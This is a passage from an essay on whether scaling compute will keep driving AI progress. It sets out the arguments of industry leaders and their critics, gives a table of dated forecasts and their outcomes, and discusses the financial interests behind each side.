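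Amodei answers the point about children by arguing that pre-training does part of the work of evolution as well as that of a child's learning, so it naturally needs more data. This makes language models' need for data look less like a weakness, but it doesn't show that they will learn a new job as quickly as a person. His hypothesis also requires more than compute, because somebody has to provide the data and find the objective.

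Altman made the economic case in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold each year, and that the value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If the first statement is right, each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. OpenAI's computing is expected to cost $50 billion in 2026, so the next step would cost $500 billion a year at constant prices. The case for spending that much depends on the third statement, which the essay does not support with any measurement.

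Their more recent statements are about the pace of AI development. In September 2026 Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2* sets out what AI legislation should include, and Zvi discussed it in December in the weekly newsletter *AI #197*. Both positions still assume that scaling works, since there would be little need to pace a method that had stopped working.

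### A record of dated predictions

| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: no model trained only on text will learn that an object moves with the table it stands on | January 2022 | No date | ChatGPT and later models answer such questions correctly. |
| LeCun: nobody in their right mind will still use language models that write token by token | May 2023 | 2028 | The leading products still rely on them. |
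| Amodei: "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could arrive | October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | No system is generally accepted as meeting this description. |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code, then essentially all of it | March 2025 | September 2025, March 2026 | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but the prediction was too early for the industry. |
| Altman: AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | 2025 | Programmers adopted agents quickly. Most other work changed much less. |
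| Altman: systems that can work out novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 | AI systems have settled open mathematical problems. |
| Sutskever: a system that learns as well as a person | November 2025 | 2030 to 2045 | Not yet due. |

LeCun was wrong about a specific ability that he thought AI could not learn from text. Amodei was more accurate about programming than about the economy as a whole, and he acknowledged that powerful AI could arrive much later than 2026. A correct forecast of progress doesn't confirm the forecaster's explanation for it.

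The benchmark gains of 2026, such as the rise of six to eight points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, also cannot show on their own whether compute or better methods produced them. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI and Anthropic released still newer models in November, so it is hard to argue that progress has stopped.

OpenAI has since shared the perplexity of its base models over time, which Zvi also discusses. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of 7.4, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Base-model perplexity reflects pre-training and excludes later reinforcement learning, but it doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of better data or methods. Zvi also found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in several ways, which resembles Sutskever's complaint about test scores.

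In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed at the end of November about how fast AI will progress. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects full automation around 2040, but thinks that by 2027 robots will do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

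### Who benefits from each view

OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to pay for hardware. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Altman would find it much harder to finance such losses if investors thought that more compute would bring little progress. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so its leaders had a similar reason to sound confident about the value of more compute.

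The critics also have investors. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion over two years. SSI accounts for $8 billion of that, including $5 billion from Nvidia. LeCun's company raised about $1 billion in 2026, and Hooker co-founded Adaption Labs, which develops AI systems that adapt after training. Sutton works with Keen Technologies, a start-up that takes his approach to learning. These companies would find it harder to attract money or staff if existing methods needed only larger computers.

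Academics, who made up most of AAAI's respondents, have less money at stake, but few of them can train a frontier model, and much of their research would matter less if scaling were enough. When SSI had much less compute than its rivals, Sutskever said that a modest amount was enough for research. He praised the value of a large computer when Nvidia was about to supply SSI with one. Nvidia can profit whether progress comes from larger computers or new ideas, because SSI's new ideas will also run on Nvidia chips.
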